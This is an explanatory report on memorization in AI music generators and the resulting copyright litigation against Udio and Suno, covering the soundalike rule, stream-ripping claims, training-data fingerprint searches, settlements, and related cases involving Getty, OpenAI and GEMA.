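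Messina and colleagues tried to prevent copying during generation. They used Stable Audio Open, whose training data is public, and selected 60 clips that the model seemed especially likely to have memorized. As the model generated audio, their method repeatedly found the most similar training clip and steered the output away from it if the two were too close. Average similarity to the training data fell from 0.69 to 0.40, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. The output also matched the user's prompt less closely, with that score falling from 0.32 to 0.14, although the paper's abstract reports no such compromise. On a second similarity measure, which the method had not used for steering, similarity fell much less, from 0.95 to 0.89. The output may therefore have remained closer to the originals than the main result suggests.

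Removing songs from a trained model, known as machine unlearning, would address memorization directly if it worked. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small version of Meta's MusicGen forget roughly 500 tracks. One method reversed the usual training on those tracks, and the other paired their descriptions with unrelated targets. The researchers used a score on which higher numbers mean less natural audio. The score rose only from 3.3 to 3.9 for the tracks MusicGen was supposed to forget, but about doubled for other music, from 4.9 to 9.5 with the first method and 9.9 with the second. The model had forgotten little and become much worse at generating other music. The scores do not show whether it could still reproduce a particular melody.

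Training a new model without the songs is the surest remedy but also the most expensive. Removing only the duplicates before retraining would make memorization less likely while keeping one copy of each song. For Udio's existing model, checking outputs for long melodic matches looks like the most practical option because it doesn't require changing the parameters. None of these measures would satisfy the labels, who argue that Udio infringed their copyrights by copying the recordings for training, regardless of what its model later produced.

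## How the imitations were used in court

In their June 2024 complaint, UMG Recordings and the other labels used the imitations only as evidence that Udio had copied their recordings for training, which they saw as the infringement. They offered the songs "as an evidentiary matter" and said they were "not presently alleging that these outputs themselves infringe" their recordings.

### The soundalike rule

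The labels had a legal reason for this restraint, since a soundalike does not infringe the copyright in a recording. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act limits the owner of a sound recording to claims over copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds" in it. Udio's near-complete version of "All I Want for Christmas Is You" could therefore match Mariah Carey's record line by line without infringing Sony's copyright in the recording. The labels sued only over recordings, not compositions.

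The labels said they might still claim that the outputs infringed if discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, revealed that the outputs "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of the recordings. That wording follows the statute, and a label might use the word "indirectly" to argue that a model trained on a recording recaptures its sounds even when it generates new audio. No court has ruled on that argument in the Udio cases.

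The labels repeated this reservation word for word when they amended their UMG Recordings complaint in October 2025. They added a claim about how Udio had obtained the music. A month earlier, Billboard had reported on datasets, supplied by an international association of music publishers, that pointed to copying from YouTube. The labels also cited Udio's written replies in discovery, in which it named YT-DLP as the download program it had used.

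### A claim that does not depend on likeness

YouTube lets people stream music but hides the address of the underlying file behind a code that changes periodically, known as a rolling cipher. The labels say Udio broke US law by getting around this cipher, a practice called stream ripping. This claim does not depend on what Udio's songs sound like, and Sony also argues that fair use is not a defence to it.

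Udio asked the court to dismiss the claim. The law forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. Udio said the cipher only prevented copying, since anyone can watch a YouTube video. The labels replied that it controlled both access and copying, like the encryption on DVDs, which courts have treated as an access control even though buyers may watch the film. Judge Alvin Hellerstein's *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (15 April 2026) let the claim proceed. He did not decide whether the cipher controls access, because he needed evidence of how it works, and he said Udio could raise the point again later.

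### What Udio admitted and denied

In its first answer, in August 2024, Udio conceded that it had built its models from a vast number of recordings, which "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by the Plaintiffs", according to passages quoted in Sony's July 2026 complaint. In its second answer, in April 2026, Udio admitted that it had taken training audio from YouTube, some of it with YT-DLP, but denied that an output's resemblance to a recording "supports the conclusion" that Udio had trained on that recording. For most of the individual songs, it said it did not know enough to admit or deny the labels' allegations.

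Udio could accept that Sony's records were probably somewhere in its data and still dispute that a similar chorus proves it. But once Udio had made that concession, the imitations became much less important as evidence of training.

Udio's main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Udio describes its training as "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public", that leads to an "ultimately non-infringing new product". A similar argument succeeded in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which an appeals court found it fair for a games company to copy Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console.

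The soundalike rule strengthens this defence. Because the labels do not claim that the outputs infringe their recordings, Udio can call its product non-infringing without defending each song. But that description holds only for the rights at issue in the labels' case, not for songwriters' rights.

Sony replies that Udio's songs serve the same purpose as the records Udio trained on and compete with them. It cites Udio's first answer, in which Udio said that users were releasing its songs commercially and that a prominent producer had sampled one.

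In its third answer, on 27 August 2026, Udio repeated the fair use defence and its admissions about YouTube. Udio also argued, Music Business Worldwide reported, that any infringement was innocent, which would allow the court to reduce damages to $200 per recording, below the usual minimum of $750. To get the reduction, Udio would have to show that it had no reason to believe it was infringing. That looks difficult, because Sony says the descriptions of its official YouTube uploads carry the ℗ symbol, which marks a copyrighted recording.

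### The search of the training data

Until March 2025, the labels had to infer what was in Udio's training data from the songs it generated. After that, their representatives could inspect the data and Udio's source code in secured rooms at the office of Udio's lawyers. They made audio fingerprints of the training files and sent them to Audible Magic, the company Udio hired to fingerprint its outputs. Audible Magic compared the fingerprints with its database of recordings supplied by copyright owners.

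Sony reports that hundreds of thousands of files matched recordings owned by its companies or their affiliates. Some of the files may be duplicates, so the number of different recordings may be smaller. Elsewhere in its complaint, Sony refers to hundreds of thousands of "works" without saying whether it removed duplicates. Udio says it lacks the information to judge the results and denies them on that basis.

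Even with that uncertainty, the search is far better evidence of copying than the imitations were. A fingerprint match identifies a particular recording, not just a tune that Udio's model might have learned from a cover. The search also covers recordings that no tester got Udio to imitate, and Sony does not need to show that the model can reproduce them. The prompt tests filled pages of the first complaint, but the July 2026 complaint describes them only briefly, as the method the labels used before they could inspect the data.

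Sony also alleges that Udio kept the files after training as a "central library" for future use. If the court treats that storage as a separate use, Udio would have to justify it even if the training was fair use.

### The settlements and the second lawsuit

By then, Sony was the only major label left in the case. Universal withdrew its claims on 5 November 2025, after its settlement and licensing deal with Udio. Warner's deal followed on 19 November and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025), also covered both recordings and publishing. When the two companies left, the case lost many of the best-known examples in the complaint. Universal owns the recordings of "My Girl", "Dancing Queen" and "My Way", and Warner owns "American Idiot". Sony was left with "All I Want for Christmas Is You", the most complete imitation, and "Billie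 Jean", one of the looser ones.

In May 2026 Sony asked to add 30,442 recordings from the fingerprint search to the 333 that remained in the lawsuit. Hellerstein refused on 29 June. He wrote that the addition would "materially alter the scope of the case", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. He was also concerned that it would delay "the legal questions at the heart of this matter", as quoted by Todd (2026) in *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs*. He did not question the matches, and he said Sony could pursue the other recordings elsewhere.

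Sony did so on 20 July, suing over 30,117 recordings. The number matters because US law sets damages per work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful:

| | Recordings | At $200 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawsuit | 333 | $66,600 | $49.95 million |
| Second lawsuit | 30,117 | $6.02 million | $4.52 billion |

Both sides in the first lawsuit were expected to ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on fair use. The court had not ruled on fair use by early December 2026.

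The settlements may become evidence. Sony argues that Udio's licences prove there is a market for training data, and that Udio harmed this market by not paying. Two California judges rejected a similar argument from book authors in June 2025. One of them found it circular, because a developer owes a fee for training only if training without permission is unlawful. Udio's licences make the market less hypothetical, but the argument is still circular.

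### The prompt logs

Udio's logs could show what ordinary users asked for and received, which the labels' tests could not. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) quotes a court order of 1 December that requires Udio to produce a sample of its "prompt and output logs" by 18 December. Boles gives the same deadline.

Sony and Udio had jointly asked for more time, so the order was less adversarial than headlines suggest. Judge Jeannette Vargas moved the deadline from 20 November. The companies had hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample, which is better evidence than the earlier songs that testers had chosen to publish. The order does not specify the sample's size or who may see it, so the results may stay confidential unless one side uses them in a public filing.

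### Musicians who sue over the outputs

Independent musicians often own both their compositions and their recordings, so the soundalike rule does not stop them from suing over a copied tune. The country singer Tony Justice brought such claims against Udio and Suno in June 2025. Judge Hellerstein dismissed the output claim against Udio in May 2026 because it lacked specific allegations, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026). He gave the singer 30 days to add them.

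In August, Massachusetts judge Dennis Saylor allowed the equivalent claim against Suno. Justice had not identified any Suno song that copied his own work either, but he had submitted about 100 examples in which Suno imitated other people's songs, along with remarks by Suno's chief executive about what the model could do. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno* quotes Saylor as finding it "a plausible inference" that Suno had done the same to Justice's songs. Imitations of famous songs helped a much less famous musician get his claim past the first stage, but he will still need to find an output that copies his own work. Bishop makes a more specific allegation, that Udio reproduced one of his choruses.

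### The legal weight of safeguards

The labels argued from the start that technical guardrails could not remedy the infringement and would only hide what was in the training data. They treated Udio's response to viral imitations as a sign of guilt, accusing the company of trying to "cover its tracks".

No filter can undo a copy that Udio has already made, as the labels argue, but safeguards can affect whether the copying was fair. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court whose decisions bind New York's trial courts found Google's scanning of millions of books fair, in part because Google showed searchers only short snippets and limited how many they could see. Those limits kept the search tool from becoming a substitute for the books.

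The US Copyright Office applied similar reasoning in the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, released in May 2025. It said the amount copied may count less against a developer if effective limits keep the model from producing protected material. But the Office was sceptical of comparisons with cases like Sega's when a developer trains on sound recordings to generate music of the same kind. Its views are influential but do not bind courts.

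Two rulings from California followed in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic had used software to block infringing text from reaching users, and the authors did not claim that any had got through. Alsup said they would have had "a different case" if it had. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria noted that even prompts designed to extract the authors' text had produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books. He ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

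Udio's position is weaker than Anthropic's or Meta's on this point. The labels extracted much more of "All I Want for Christmas Is You" than the authors who sued Meta extracted from its model. The imitations therefore have a second use in court. If Udio cites its safeguards in support of fair use, Sony can play the songs that got past them. Udio can answer that those songs contained none of the actual sounds Sony owns, so its safeguards had nothing of Sony's to block. That is a serious answer under the soundalike rule, although it would not help against a songwriter's claim.

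Safeguards against copying would also do little to prevent another harm. Chhabria wrote that AI could flood the market with new works, including songs, that compete with the originals without copying them, and he thought this would often defeat a fair use defence. Alsup disagreed, likening it to competition from schoolchildren who have learned to write well. If the New York court follows Chhabria, the artist-name filter is nearly irrelevant, because an original song in a popular genre can also compete with Sony's records. Udio's later ban on downloads addresses this harm more directly, but it came about 18 months after the service opened.

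In England, a prompt filter helped to end part of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, had sued over images that resembled its photographs. Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, and Getty dropped that claim during the trial in 2025. Getty had wanted a court order to stop the outputs, and the block had already largely stopped them. Sony, however, wants damages for past copying, which a new filter could not provide.

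### Whether a model can be a copy

The High Court in London rejected another of Getty's claims on 4 November 2025, that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Justice Joanna Smith found that the model's parameters did not store the photographs and never had, so the model was not a copy, even though its developers had used copies to train it. Getty received permission to appeal.

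A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in a case against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court concluded that the model had memorized the lyrics and that its parameters therefore contained copies, even though the parameters were only numbers. It ruled that the German exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for analysis, did not cover these copies. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

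The evidence explains some of the difference. GEMA had examples of specific lyrics reproduced almost unchanged, while the London court considered whether the model as a whole stored Getty's photographs. The courts also applied different laws. Still, Smith's description of a model that stores nothing would be hard to apply to one that can reproduce a lyric on request.

GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, against Suno, in a case over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that GEMA alleged Suno's models had memorized substantial parts of existing songs, and that the court barred Suno from producing close imitations of the six without permission. According to the German music site laut.de, in *KI-Urteil* (2026), the ban also covers using the songs for training,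 and Suno had admitted using "Forever Young" and other works during development. Suno must disclose its earnings and pay damages that the court has yet to set.

GEMA represents songwriters, so it could sue over the imitations themselves, which the American labels could not do. When the Munich court ruled against Suno, neither that judgment nor its earlier one against OpenAI was final. OpenAI's appeal was pending, and Suno was still considering an appeal in August.

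In the United States, Sony's allegation that Udio's models have "indelibly memorized" its recordings resembles the Munich theory. The Copyright Office has said that a model's parameters may count as copies of works it has memorized. But the soundalike rule would probably apply to the model as well as to the songs it generates, so Sony would have to show that Udio's parameters preserve the sounds of Carey's recording of "All I Want for Christmas Is You", not just the tune. None of the published tests has shown this.
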